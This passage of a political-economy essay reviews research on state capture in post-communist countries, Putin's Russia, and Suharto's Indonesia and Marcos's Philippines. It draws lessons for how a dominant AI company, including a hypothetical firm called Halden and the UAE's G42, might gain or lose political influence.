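Hellman and Kaufmann report that, among countries reforming at the same pace, capture was much lower where civil liberties were stronger. In high-capture countries, firms that practised capture grew more than twice as fast as others and were more than five times as likely to report that their property rights had become more secure. In low-capture countries, paying for laws brought few advantages. But business as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones, and the average firm's property was less secure.

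Many of the firms that captured the state were new. Large older firms with formal ties to the state often had influence without paying for it. New firms had to compete with them despite weak courts and hostile regulators, and Hellman and colleagues conclude that some paid politicians for protection that the law should have given everyone. Firms gained no comparable benefit from bribing the officials who applied the rules. An AI company could gain influence either way, as a newcomer that pays politicians for an advantage over established industries or as an established supplier whose advice ministers take without being paid.

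Capture also depends on how many firms can buy influence. In *Intervention, corruption and capture* (2000), Hellman and the economist Mark Schankerman argue that the distortions might be small if all firms could buy laws equally easily, so they looked at what share of the affected firms made such payments. For example, if 30 firms in 100 suffer from bought laws and only six of those 30 pay for any, influence is highly concentrated. Reform went more slowly in high-capture countries. The reforms those countries carried out did little to improve what the state provided for business, such as law and order or fair taxation, probably because the captors had helped design them.

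Hellman and Schankerman also found signs of bargaining. State-owned firms faced more political interference than private firms in the same country, but they paid less in bribes and got more subsidies. But countries with more interference also had more subsidies and bribery. Politicians may have created extra regulations to have something to sell, sometimes at the request of firms that wanted to burden their competitors. A few companies can thus capture a state while its officials exploit the rest.

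### What managers could not or would not say

The survey measures what managers believed and were willing to tell a stranger. A manager in Tashkent had more reason to be careful than one in Budapest, so Uzbekistan's low score may partly reflect fear. Ismail (2025) observes that capture is harder to expose in less democratic countries and more covert where institutions are weak. Both problems would make the index least reliable in undemocratic regimes with weak institutions, where outsiders would most like to check it.

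One odd result is a reason for caution about the survey answers. About 75 per cent of firms in Moldova, Russia and Ukraine said they did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property rights, as one would expect from those countries' capture scores. But only about 25 per cent said this in Azerbaijan, which had the highest capture score of all, the same share as in Hungary and Estonia. Managers in Azerbaijan may have trusted the courts to protect them while others bought rulings, or they may have understood the questions differently.

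The samples were also small. With 135 firms, a result of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The gap between Moldova and Hungary is far too wide to be due to chance, but the order of countries with similar scores means little.

A dominant AI firm would be especially hard to detect this way, because a random sample of 135 companies would almost certainly miss it. Its competitors and customers might report that someone had bought a law, but only if they knew about it and money had gone to officials. Hellman and colleagues used the same survey to measure influence without payments, but kept it separate from the capture index. If a government followed the firm's advice because it had no other source of advice, the country's capture score would therefore not rise. The index also leaves out capture by rulers or parties.

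The two banks repeated their survey in 2002 and several times afterwards. In 2004, Kaufmann used a World Economic Forum survey of executives in 104 countries and found little capture in Scandinavia and much more in the United States, Brazil and much of the former Soviet Union. When he included legal forms of capture, he found that rich countries often had little everyday bribery but a good deal of capture.

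Two decades after Moldova's high score in 1999, BTI (2020), a regular assessment of developing and transition countries, still described the state as captured, now by a single oligarch, Vladimir Plahotniuc. Moldova held contested elections throughout, so elections alone do not stop one rich man from gaining control of a small, poor state.

### Testing the two explanations

In *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (2005), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev compared Hellman's theory with the J-curve, using data on 25 post-communist countries from 1989 to 1999. He judged reform by two results, inflation and the change in real income per person since 1987. He then estimated what would happen in a typical country under different political conditions.

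The typical country would have inflation of about 55 per cent as a democracy and more than 110 per cent as a harsh autocracy. Its income would be about 24 per cent below the 1987 level as a democracy and 32 per cent below it as a harsh autocracy. Inflation would be 42 per cent under a four-party government and 88 per cent under a one-party government. These estimates fit Hellman's theory. Slantchev also found no sign that high unemployment made matters worse, which would be expected, particularly in democracies, if angry losers were the main threat to reform. Higher unemployment went with lower inflation and stronger growth.

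Long-serving governments did slightly better than short-lived ones, which goes against Hellman's argument that winners capture secure governments. The difference was mostly in autocracies, and a government's length of service mattered little in democracies. The benefit therefore seems to have come from having to answer to many people, and probably not from frequent changes of government. A government can answer to many people for years if it keeps winning elections.

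Slantchev considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to measure the winners' influence systematically, because so much of it works through personal contacts. He found that more accountable governments had better economies, as one would expect if they resisted the winners, but his results do not show directly that they did.

### When more vetoes help

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy, such as a coalition party or a second chamber. Political scientists usually expect more veto players to mean less change. Hellman's finding about coalitions seems to contradict this. *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky, 2007) offers a way to reconcile the two.

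Suppose reform runs from 0, a planned economy, to 10, a full market economy. The country is at 0, and its president wants to stop at 4. If he decides alone, the country goes to 4. Now suppose parliament must also agree, wants to reach 10, and drafts the bills. The president will accept any bill that leaves the country no further from 4 than it is now, so he will accept anything up to 8. Parliament proposes 8, and the country reforms twice as far as it would have under the president alone.

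Once the country is at 8, the president wants to go back to 4 and parliament wants to go on to 10. Each blocks the other, so the country stays at 8. The extra veto player first pushes reform forward and then freezes it. It pushes reform forward only if both sides want to move in the same direction at the start and the one who wants more can set the agenda.

Gehlbach and Malesky tested this on 24 countries, using EBRD ratings of reform converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Near the bottom of the scale, a typical increase in veto players raised a country's score by about two additional points a year, roughly half of the average yearly change. The benefit shrank as reform progressed, and past a score somewhere between 43 and 51, additional veto players slowed reform. They controlled for other possible causes, including wealth, war and distance from Western Europe.

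The turning point varied by reform. It came at about 72 for freeing trade and about 83 for selling off shops and small services, but at around 40 to 44 for restructuring large enterprises and reforming banks, which earlier winners had most reason to resist. The main analysis found no clear effect of veto players on competition policy, which would matter most against a dominant firm.

These results limit the lessons we can draw from Hellman. Sharing power helped countries move away from central planning but did much less to help them finish the hardest reforms. It may still have protected the reforms they had already made. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky, 2010) models a special interest that prefers inefficient, partial reform. In the model, additional veto players can weaken that interest's influence over policy, and they make a country less likely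 to undo past reforms.

### Wealth that arrives before the rules

Hellman and Kaufmann think post-communist countries were particularly vulnerable because they were redistributing property while rewriting the rules of the economy. A firm that got a favourable clause into a new law could profit from it for decades.

Fast adoption of AI could create a similar opportunity. Suppose a government lets hospitals use Halden's software to rank patients before parliament has decided who must test it and who pays when it makes a fatal mistake. Halden, like the oil exporter, profits from a half-finished reform, so it will oppose a law that would make it liable, even though it supported the one that let hospitals buy its product. By then it will have the money to fight the new law, and the hospitals that depend on its software may take its side.

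The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis*, a guide for practitioners, predicts that capture will be most common where new firms struggle to enter a market, rents are large, and government action decides which firms succeed. Building frontier AI is expensive enough to keep most firms out, and its developers depend on governments for permits, chips and legal protection. Large rents are less certain, because competition between the leading firms and from open models could hold prices down.

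In the 1990s, most of the new fortunes came from property, credit or raw materials that the state had controlled, so officials could often choose who became rich. AI firms, by contrast, have earned most of their money from customers and raised the rest from investors, and they are based in countries that already had courts, tax offices and competition law. The post-communist comparison fits better where a country adopts AI while still building such institutions. However, a state can sell its oil company only once, while people keep finding new uses for AI, and each use may produce early winners before lawmakers catch up.

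Another difference is that politicians in many of these countries agreed around 1990 that central planning had to go, so more veto players could mean faster reform. Politicians have no such agreement about AI, since some want strict testing and others want fewer rules. By Gehlbach and Malesky's reasoning, extra veto players would then slow down any new law. A firm that wanted parliament to grant it a monopoly would have to win over every veto player, but a firm that was making money because no rule yet applied to it would need only one to block a new rule.

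## Russia after 2000: the state takes back control from the oligarchs

Many of the men who owned Russia's largest companies in 1997 still owned them in 2003, but by then the state had taken back political control from them. Russia had competitive elections and a weak central government under President Boris Yeltsin, then moved toward personalist autocracy under Vladimir Putin, who took over at the end of 1999. Russia therefore comes close to a test of how a change of regime affects the political power of the same owners. The comparison is imperfect because a financial crisis in 1998 ruined some of the owners and the state's finances later improved.

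### Loans for shares

In 1995 the Russian government was desperate for money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation but had raised about $36 million by September, partly because parliament had banned the sale of stakes in oil companies. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes a way round the ban proposed by the banker Vladimir Potanin. Selected businessmen lent the government about $800 million and held shares in 12 state companies as collateral. If the government did not repay them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit. The government did not repay, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

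Insiders rigged the bidding. The first auction was held in the Siberian town of Surgut, where the local airport closed that day. The winner was the pension fund of the oil company whose shares were on offer. At the last auction, according to The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies*, two linked bidders offered slightly more than the minimum and the organisers rejected a rival on a technicality. The banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky got 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for $160 million. The whole company was worth about $33 billion in 2003.

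Treisman thinks the scheme was corrupt but smaller than its reputation suggests. The shares made up 8 to 10 per cent of a tiny stock market. Khodorkovsky paid about 45 per cent less than the market price, while governments in ten other emerging markets sold their companies at an average discount of 34 per cent. The buyers also took a risk, because the Communist candidate was expected to win the June 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals.

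This risk gave the lenders a strong reason to help Yeltsin, since they could take the shares only after the election. They probably would have helped him anyway. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used his television channel, NTV, to support Yeltsin's campaign. After Yeltsin won, Potanin joined the government.

Russians called such men oligarchs, meaning businessmen rich enough to influence national politics. Some of them shaped the rules. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) describes how the head of the largest carmaker became first deputy prime minister in charge of economic policy, and how carmakers usually got the import protection they wanted. But officials could still refuse an oligarch. In 1997 they sold a stake in the telephone company Svyazinvest to the highest bidder, Potanin, although Gusinsky had wanted it. Gusinsky and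 a fellow media owner, Boris Berezovsky, used their press and television to attack the ministers responsible. So Yeltsin's Russia had a good deal of state capture, but no single firm came close to informal rule.

### Capture in the regions

Russia's regions had wide freedom to set their own economic policy in the 1990s, so researchers could compare dozens of governments within one country. *Laws for Sale* (Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev, 2005) examines regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 for favours to 978 named firms, each of which had at some point been among the five largest in its region. Favours included tax breaks, subsidies, cheap loans, free state property and permission to pay taxes late.

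The study measured capture by how concentrated favours were among firms. A region that grants ten favours has a low capture score if five firms get two each. If one firm gets eight, the score is high, and that firm has 80 per cent of the political influence. Unlike the 1999 survey of managers in post-communist countries, this method does not depend on anyone admitting to a bribe.

Favoured firms increased sales and employment faster than other large firms, invested more and earned higher profits, and their advantage was greater in more captured regions. In those regions, firms without influence stagnated and small businesses lost ground. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya (2006) note in a follow-up, *State Capture: From Yeltsin to Putin*, that regional governments there also collected less tax and had more trouble with unpaid bills. Capture had no clear effect on a region's total growth, so it seems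 mainly to have moved income from outsiders to insiders.

A high score does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because a region with one huge factory might subsidise it to save jobs. But the effects on other businesses and on tax revenue make the pattern across regions hard to explain as good policy.

### The bargain of July 2000

Before his election in March 2000, Putin promised to keep all business interests at an equal distance. In May masked security officers raided Gusinsky's media company, whose channel had criticised the war in Chechnya, and in June prosecutors jailed him. By mid-July investigators were also looking into the oil company Lukoil and Potanin's mining company, Norilsk Nickel. Khodorkovsky told a Swiss newspaper that he might be arrested at any time, according to Lambroschini (2000), reporting for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

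On 28 July Putin met 21 business leaders at the Kremlin. He told them that they had largely built this state themselves and should not blame the mirror for what they saw in it. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, he offered to respect the oligarchs' property and leave the privatisations alone if they paid their taxes and did not use their power against him. A week later, 57 per cent of Russians told pollsters they knew about the deal.

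The Kremlin had already refused to put anything in writing, so Putin could decide for himself what counted as a breach, and no court could hold him to his side of the agreement.

Under the bargain, the oligarchs kept their companies and some of their influence. Guriev and Rachinsky traced the owners of about 1,700 large firms in the summer of 2003 and found that 22 business groups controlled 39 per cent of the firms' sales and 42 per cent of their jobs. The groups had 72 per cent of sales in the oil industry and 80 per cent in aluminium. Their lobby, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, met Putin regularly and sometimes drafted laws. It won lower taxes and freer movement of capital, but pushed much less for a strong competition authority, which would have helped newcomers. On the scale from absorption to informal rule, the oligarchs had moved back to the middle, where they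 could bargain over economic policy as long as they left the presidency alone.

### Television, then oil

The state took the television channels first. Amy Knight's *The Kremlin's Noose* (2024) describes how Putin's press minister visited Gusinsky in jail and offered to drop the charges if he sold his company to Gazprom, the state gas monopoly. Gusinsky agreed, left for Spain and tried to back out, but by April 2001 Gazprom had taken control of his channel, NTV.

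Berezovsky had backed Putin's rise and owned 49 per cent of ORT, another national channel. In August 2000 ORT broadcast interviews with the mothers of sailors who had died on the submarine *Kursk*, and Putin told Berezovsky to give up control of the channel. Berezovsky went into exile. According to Knight, Berezovsky said he sold his shares for $175 million because Roman Abramovich, a fellow oligarch, met him and warned that a friend of Berezovsky's would otherwise stay in prison for a very long time. Abramovich denied that the meeting took place, and a London judge rejected Berezovsky's version in 2012.

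Khodorkovsky stayed in Russia. In 2003 he openly criticised corruption in Putin's administration and funded opposition parties and independent media. He may have thought the bargain allowed this, since he was not challenging Putin himself. Police arrested him that October, and the tax authorities then billed his company, Yukos, for enormous back taxes. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production unit to collect the money. An unknown company won, and the state oil company Rosneft bought the winner within days. The state had used tax law as cover to absorb the unit, through an auction that looked much like those of 1995.

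### Why the owners did not resist together

The state worked mainly through the interior ministry, the FSB security service, the tax police and the prosecutors, as Jensen (2000) pointed out on the day of the Kremlin meeting. These agencies rarely had to invent an offence, because few large fortunes of the 1990s could withstand scrutiny of the auctions and tax returns behind them. They could also choose whom to investigate. Jensen noted that two bankers who had financed Putin's election campaign, Abramovich and Aleksandr Mamut, had so far escaped. Their protection may have been incomplete, since *The Head of State Meets the Oligarchs…* (Abbas, 2001) lists Abramovich's oil company among the firms that faced raids or criminal cases that summer.

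Selective prosecution makes resistance hard to organise. Suppose there are 20 oligarchs and the state prosecutes one a year. An oligarch who keeps quiet has a 5 per cent chance of being next, but if he protests alone, he will almost certainly be next. All 20 might stop the prosecutions by acting together, but each would rather let the other 19 take the risk. Potanin and the head of Lukoil both protested publicly when prosecutors jailed Gusinsky, and both of their companies were soon under investigation.

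The oligarchs were also rivals, and some could gain from another's fall. When Berezovsky complained to Putin about Gusinsky's arrest, Putin reminded him that Gusinsky had been at the top of Berezovsky's own list of enemies. According to Jensen, the tax case against Lukoil may have been meant partly to keep it out of an auction for another oil company that Abramovich's firm was considering bidding for. In the coalition model, the weaker members join forces to expel the strongest, but in Russia the ruler expelled the oligarchs one at a time and the rest let him.

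### What had changed since 1996

The oligarchs were already rivals in 1996, so rivalry alone cannot explain the reversal. They worked together then because a Communist victory would have threatened all of them, whereas Putin threatened only those who crossed him.

The public's hostility mattered a great deal, but it probably wasn't new. In a poll of July 2003, 88 per cent of Russians said that all large fortunes were illegally acquired, and 77 per cent wanted at least a partial review of privatisation. Guriev and Rachinsky argue that this made Putin's threat to expropriate oligarchs credible, since he could expect most voters to approve. It also meant the oligarchs could not appeal to the public for help. Berezovsky's warnings about the danger to democracy were sensible, but hardly anyone thought he was sincere.

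Under Yeltsin, regional governors and the firms allied with them often topped up the pay of local police, which gave the police a reason to be loyal to them rather than to Moscow. In May 2000 Putin changed this by dividing the country among seven envoys with authority over the regional police and security services. The courts gave the oligarchs little protection, just as they had failed in the 1990s to stop several oligarchs from bending the law to squeeze out minority shareholders.

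The state's finances had also changed. The government had to borrow from the bankers in 1995 and kept borrowing from them until the crisis of August 1998, which destroyed two of the main banking groups. Oil prices then recovered and were at a historic high when the state broke up Yukos. With oil revenue, the government did not need the oligarchs' loans and could risk frightening investors. But it could also have left the oligarchs alone, and oil revenue does not explain why it targeted its critics.

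Control of the police and no longer needing the bankers' loans therefore seem to best explain why the state acted when it did. The owners put up so little resistance because they were rivals and unpopular. The change of regime helped cause the struggle but was also partly a result of it. By taking over the television channels, Putin removed his loudest critics more than two years before he moved against Khodorkovsky.

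### New captors for old

In May 2000 the banker Pyotr Aven told American diplomats that Putin owed nothing to any oligarch and could fight corruption by setting a good example, according to a cable released by the Clinton Library (2026). Berezovsky had told parliament that spring that if Putin eliminated one oligarch, others would come, a forecast that has held up better than Aven's.

Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya extended the study of regional laws to 2003 and found that capture had not fallen under Putin. A law enacted at the end of 1999 had restricted tax breaks for individual firms, so regions gave them more subsidies and cheap loans instead. But private firms whose owners had taken part in loans for shares lost their advantage, and firms owned by the federal government became the most successful lobbyists. Small businesses did as badly in captured regions as before. The data end before the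 break-up of Yukos and cover only regional favours, so they cannot show who influenced the Kremlin.

At the national level, Guriev and Rachinsky expected officials to extract more from the oligarchs after Khodorkovsky's arrest. Some of this had already happened in 2003, when the Kremlin renovated a palace in St Petersburg for $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million. Oligarchs covered the cost with "voluntary" donations of $10 million each. The ruling party also raised $150 million from them that year. Belton (2026), in *Putin and the Oligarchs*, goes further and describes a group of former KGB men who took over the country's assets and enriched themselves.

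If so, state capture by firms gave way to officials using public power to take a share of private companies. This could be worse for the economy. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose by 62 per cent at the companies oligarchs had bought through loans for shares and by 15 per cent at three state-owned companies. The oligarchs may have chosen fields with more room to grow, although Treisman found that their companies had been less productive than the others when the oligarchs bought them.

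### A firm with no police of its own

The oligarchs had money, television stations and a large part of Russian industry, but they relied on the state to enforce their ownership. A dominant AI firm would be in the same position. If Halden decided health policy because ministers always took its advice, a new president who controlled the prosecutors could jail its directors and offer to drop the charges if they sold the company, as happened to Gusinsky. Having helped the president into office would not protect them, just as it did not protect Berezovsky.

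Being valuable might not protect a dominant AI firm from the state. Yukos was once Russia's most valuable company, and Putin went ahead with dismantling it even though its shares lost about 80 per cent of their price and capital fled the country. He seems to have valued the warning to other owners more than the money. A ruler who feels threatened may therefore accept losses that make no commercial sense.

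Halden could keep its engineers and computers in another country, a defence that Yukos lacked because its oilfields could not be moved. Many oligarchs had moved their families and money abroad by the spring of 2000, according to Brookings' *The Kremlin's Power Play* (2016), but their companies stayed within the state's reach. From abroad, Halden could shut down the software that the tax office runs on. This would protect it only if it had prepared before the police arrived, and only while the state had no other supplier. If the police and army also ran on its software, Halden would have some hold over them, which the oligarchs never had.

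## Indonesia under Suharto and the Philippines under Marcos: business that depends on one ruler

Unlike Putin, who took on businessmen who had grown rich before he came to power, Suharto and Ferdinand Marcos created many of the tycoons they dealt with. Suharto, a general, ruled Indonesia from 1967 to 1998. Marcos won the Philippine presidency in 1965, declared martial law in 1972 and fell to a popular uprising in 1986. Both men gave whole industries to relatives and friends, whom their critics called cronies. These firms kept their privileges only as long as the ruler wanted them to, so they had not captured the state, even though decree after decree favoured a handful of them.

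### Industries as gifts

Liem Sioe Liong, a Chinese immigrant trader, supplied Suharto's troops in Central Java in the 1950s. After Suharto took power, Liem got a licence to import cloves, which Indonesians smoke in their cigarettes, and then control of most of the country's flour milling. A state agency imported the wheat and paid him to mill it, so he took little commercial risk. His Salim Group became the country's largest conglomerate. Liem belonged to an ethnic minority that many Indonesians resented, so he could hardly have led a political movement. A ruler has good reason to enrich someone who is unlikely to become a political rival.

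Suharto's eldest daughter built toll roads, his second son owned a television station, and his youngest son, Tommy, received a monopoly on buying cloves from farmers. In 1996 the government exempted Tommy's "national car" from import duties and luxury tax, even though it was made in South Korea.

Unlike Suharto, Marcos came to power in a country that already had powerful business families. According to Kang's *Crony Capitalism* (2002), he attacked the families that might threaten him, enriched those that were loyal, and left the rest alone as long as they did not interfere with him.

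Eduardo Cojuangco was loyal to Marcos, who in 1979 ordered every coconut processor to sell to Cojuangco's company, United Coconut Mills, or affiliate with it. The defence minister chaired the company, and Cojuangco sat on the board of the agency that regulated the industry. Roberto Benedicto headed the government's sugar commission, took over plantations on the grounds that they were inefficient, and created a bank that controlled loans to growers. Herminio Disini, who played golf with Marcos, paid a 10 per cent import tax in the cigarette-filter business while his competitors paid 100 per cent, and he soon had 90 per cent of the market.

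The Lopez family was Marcos's most dangerous rival among the old families. It owned the electricity company Meralco, the television network ABS-CBN, a newspaper, a bank, an airline and sugar mills. Fernando Lopez was Marcos's vice-president, but the two had fallen out by 1971. On 22 September 1972, as martial law began, troops occupied ABS-CBN and seized the newspaper's printing presses. Imelda Marcos's brother eventually bought the presses, worth 50 million pesos, for 500,000. Marcos accused the family of not paying taxes, took the network for almost nothing and gained control of Meralco by subtler means. Meanwhile, the heir to the family fortune was in jail on a sedition charge.

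One politician told Kang that Marcos first targeted companies with a steady cash flow, such as Meralco, because someone with cash can pay anybody off. An AI company with millions of subscribers would attract a ruler like Marcos for the same reason.

Marcos nearly always went through the courts or issued a decree. When he wanted two banks that belonged to Vicente Tan, Marcos had Tan arrested for "economic sabotage" in 1974 and held him until he agreed to sell. The Kremlin later treated Gusinsky in much the same way. Although the use of legal procedures did not help Tan, Kang thinks even this abuse of the law mattered because it kept alive the idea that rulers must follow them.

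Loyalty did not guarantee a business owner the ruler's lasting support either. Ricardo Silverio's company assembled Toyotas, and in 1981 Marcos exempted it from a local-parts rule that General Motors and Ford had to follow. But Silverio's son courted Marcos's eldest daughter, and the palace considered the son unsuitable. The Silverios fell from favour, and the company went bankrupt in 1984, owing a state bank a billion pesos.

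### The price of a friendship with Suharto

Firms close to Suharto benefited from the connection, but it was hard to measure by how much. Profits are a poor guide because a favoured firm may spend its extra income on staying in favour. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, used share prices instead. If investors believe that a firm depends on the president, its share price should fall on news that he is ill.

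Fisman took his measure of dependence from the Castle Group, a Jakarta consulting firm that helped foreign companies find local partners. Its consultants had rated the 25 largest Indonesian business groups from one to five by how much their profits depended on political connections. These groups had 79 listed companies. The companies of Suharto's children all scored five, as did those of Liem and of the timber tycoons Bob Hasan and Prajogo Pangestu. The Bakrie brothers' companies scored one. The ratings were opinions, but the consultants' work depended on knowing about these connections. Companies that scored five paid on average 15 per cent of their profits in tax, compared with 23 per cent for those that scored one, though only five companies had that lowest score.

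Fisman then searched news reports and found six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about Suharto's health reached the exchange. In July 1996, for example, the government announced that Suharto was travelling to Germany for a check-up, and the main share index fell 2.3 per cent that day. For each episode, Fisman fitted a straight line to estimate how much worse shares did with each extra point of dependence.

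| Episode | Extra loss per point of dependence (percentage points) | Implied gap between scores of five and one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–1 February 1995 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| 27 April 1995 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 29 April 1996 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 4–9 July 1996 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| 26 July 1996 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 1–3 April 1997 | 0.90 | 3.6 |

Dependent companies did worse every time, although the first three estimates were imprecise. They also did worse when the news was more alarming, which Fisman judged by how far the Jakarta index fell after he had removed movements it shared with other Asian markets. Pooling the six episodes gave him, in effect, this formula:

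extra loss per point = 0.19 + 0.28 × (percentage fall in the index)

Suharto survived every scare, so share prices reflected only a higher chance of losing him. To estimate the full value of a connection, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the index would have dropped if Suharto had died suddenly. The most common answer was 20 per cent. With that figure, the formula gives an extra loss of about 5.8 percentage points for each point of dependence. The scale spans four points, so the most dependent companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent.

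Fisman's 23 per cent is the gap between the most and least dependent companies, though it is often read as the share of a connected firm's value that came from Suharto. The figure is imprecise because, as Fisman acknowledges, it rests on a guess by bankers and an extrapolation far beyond the data. The extrapolation is so large that, with the index down 20 per cent, his equation has the least dependent companies gaining about 6 per cent and the most dependent losing about 17, so every company in the sample would have beaten the market. The gap may still be roughly right, and it could even be too small if investors expected some connections to outlive Suharto.

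The basic finding is better supported. Connected companies might have been more sensitive to bad news of any kind, so Fisman looked at the days after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997 and the days after sharp falls on the American market. A company's dependence on Suharto made no difference to how its shares performed on those days. The basic finding also changed little when he left out shares that nobody had traded.

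Fisman learned almost nothing from what should have been the decisive test, Suharto's resignation in May 1998. Shares in dependent companies did not fall systematically further than others in those months. This result is hard to interpret because riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue were also affecting the market, investors had expected the change, and the new president, B. J. Habibie, was an old associate of Suharto's.

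### The vice-president's heart

Raymond Fisman and four co-authors tried a similar method on the United States in *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (2012). Dick Cheney, vice-president from 2001 to 2009, had run the oil-services company Halliburton and had a weak heart. The researchers identified companies tied to Cheney through links between boards and examined how their shares moved on news of his heart attacks, his selection as running mate, and changes in the odds of a Bush victory and of war in Iraq. A working-paper version, *The Value of Connections to Dick Cheney*, put the value of such ties at zero.

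The comparison does not establish that friendship with a politician is very valuable in an autocracy and worthless in a democracy. Cheney was not president, and investors already knew about his heart trouble, so another heart attack may have given them little new information. The Castle Group rated how much a company depended on politics, while a link between boards shows only that people probably knew each other. A study that relies on board links would be more likely to find no effect even if the favours were real.

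Other American studies do find effects. A study described by the Cato Institute found that companies' shares gained about 0.9 per cent more than expected over the 51 days around their executives' meetings at the White House. Meetings with the president and his top aides accounted for most of the gain, and cancelled visits brought no significant gain. Research reported by the Nashville radio station WPLN found that when politicians died suddenly, shares of companies with local ties to them fell by an average of 4 per cent in the United States and 1.7 per cent worldwide. If the value of connections depended only on how democratic a country is, the fall should have been smaller in the United States than worldwide.

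In an older study that Fisman cites, companies with ties to Senator Henry Jackson lost value when he died unexpectedly, while companies with ties to his successor on the Armed Services Committee gained. Those favours came with the committee seat, whereas in Indonesia they depended on Suharto himself, and nobody knew who would hand them out after him, or whether anyone would. An American company can also protect itself by befriending both parties, but Liem had nobody else to befriend.

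### Hostages, predators and rent seekers

Fisman's numbers show that investors thought the tycoons needed Suharto, but not why he needed them less. Kang offers an explanation based on how coherent the state is and how concentrated business is. A state is coherent if its leaders can set policy without giving in to outside pressure and can make officials carry it out. Business is concentrated if a few large, diversified groups dominate it.

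| | Coherent state | Divided state |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated business** | Mutual hostages: the two sides collude, and corruption is moderate | Rent seeking: business plunders the state, and corruption is high |
| **Dispersed business** | Predatory state: rulers plunder business, and corruption is high | Laissez-faire: neither side can exploit the other, and corruption is low |

Mutual hostages are a government and a group of firms that could each badly hurt the other. Kang compares them to a bank and a borrower who owes so much that the borrower could ruin the bank too. Either side would gain in the short run by taking everything, but each holds back because the other would retaliate. They therefore share the spoils and keep them within limits. Kang's example is South Korea before 1987.

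The Philippines before 1972 was a case of rent seeking. Presidents had to bargain with Congress, where the big families placed their own people. Most of these families also owned a bank, so the government could not punish them by withholding credit. In the 1950s, textile manufacturers considered their efforts at the central bank as important as those at their factories. Spending on the 1969 election campaign may have equalled a quarter of the national budget.

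Martial law reversed this. With Congress gone, a family could no longer protect itself by getting a friend elected and had to go to Marcos. He also disarmed local strongmen and took control of the police from the mayors, weakening local leaders as Putin weakened Russia's governors in 2000. Kang classes the result as a predatory state and says that the country swung "like a pendulum" from one extreme to the other. He thinks it moved toward laissez-faire after 1986.

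One difficulty with this account is that a country moves from rent seeking to predation in the table only if business becomes dispersed as well as the state becoming coherent. But the families were much the same in 1973 as in 1971, and just as rich until Marcos began seizing their property. Kang's answer is that the families were individually strong but very bad at acting together, with weak business associations and a habit of hiding information from one another. If Kang is right, the table should classify business by whether firms can act together, and a ruler can move his country into the predatory box by setting them against each other. Kang takes the starting positions as given and has no single measure of coherence, so his scheme describes such a change better than it predicts one.

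A single dominant AI firm would not have the families' problem of coordinating with one another. It would be ideally placed to extract rents from a divided government. The firm and a coherent government could become mutual hostages, but only if the firm could do the government serious harm. Size alone would not protect it any more than it protected Meralco.

### What the cronies kept

Few of the cronies lost everything when their patrons fell. In May 1998, rioters burned Liem's house in Jakarta and depositors rushed to withdraw their money from his bank, which the state then took over. His family handed over shares in more than 100 companies to settle the bank's debts, but they kept Indofood, the country's largest noodle maker, and his son rebuilt the group. Hasan went to prison for defrauding the government over a forest-mapping contract. Tommy Suharto went to prison for ordering the murder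 of a judge who had convicted him of corruption, and was still wealthy when he was released in 2006. Pangestu, who had the same dependence score as the others, later became one of the richest people in Indonesia.

*Does Democratization Promote Competition*, a World Bank working paper on Indonesian manufacturing, is consistent with these accounts. Firms connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned, but competition increased only modestly overall.

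In the Philippines, Cojuangco fled on the same day as Marcos, returned in 1989 and ran for president in 1992. By 1998 he was again chairman of San Miguel, the country's biggest food and drink company. The state spent 25 years in court trying to take his personal stake of about 20 per cent and lost, though it won a larger block of shares bought with a levy on coconut farmers. Benedicto gave up many of his assets in a settlement but kept others. The Lopez family got ABS-CBN and Meralco back from the new government but was still not fully secure. In 2020 President Rodrigo Duterte's allies in Congress refused to renew the broadcasting franchise of ABS-CBN, with which he had quarrelled.

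Privileges that existed only by decree, such as the clove and coconut monopolies, ended soon after the rulers fell. Factories, brands and foreign holdings were much harder to take away. People still wanted the firms' products, such as noodles, and the new governments wanted the jobs. These governments were also less able to seize assets, because power was now spread among parties, courts and legislators, and a rich defendant could drag out a case for decades. So when a personalist ruler falls, a firm loses its favours but may also gain independence from the government. An AI firm with good models and customers abroad would survive such a change better than one whose main asset was an exclusive government contract.

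### A ruling family's AI companies

The nearest present-day counterpart is the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies in which oil-rich Abu Dhabi is the most powerful. The country's main AI company, G42, builds data centres and supplies AI to government, health care and finance. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. Microsoft owns a minority stake, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*.

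Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an investment company that a government council on AI set up in 2024 through G42 and the state fund Mubadala. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026). Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX was one of the lead investors when OpenAI raised $122 billion. Such stakes bring Abu Dhabi profits and access, but they do not let it run the American firms.

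The companies also serve the state's diplomacy. In October 2026, G42 signed preliminary agreements in Athens on AI infrastructure and government services, with Abu Dhabi's crown prince attending, according to *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* (Nagraj, 2026).

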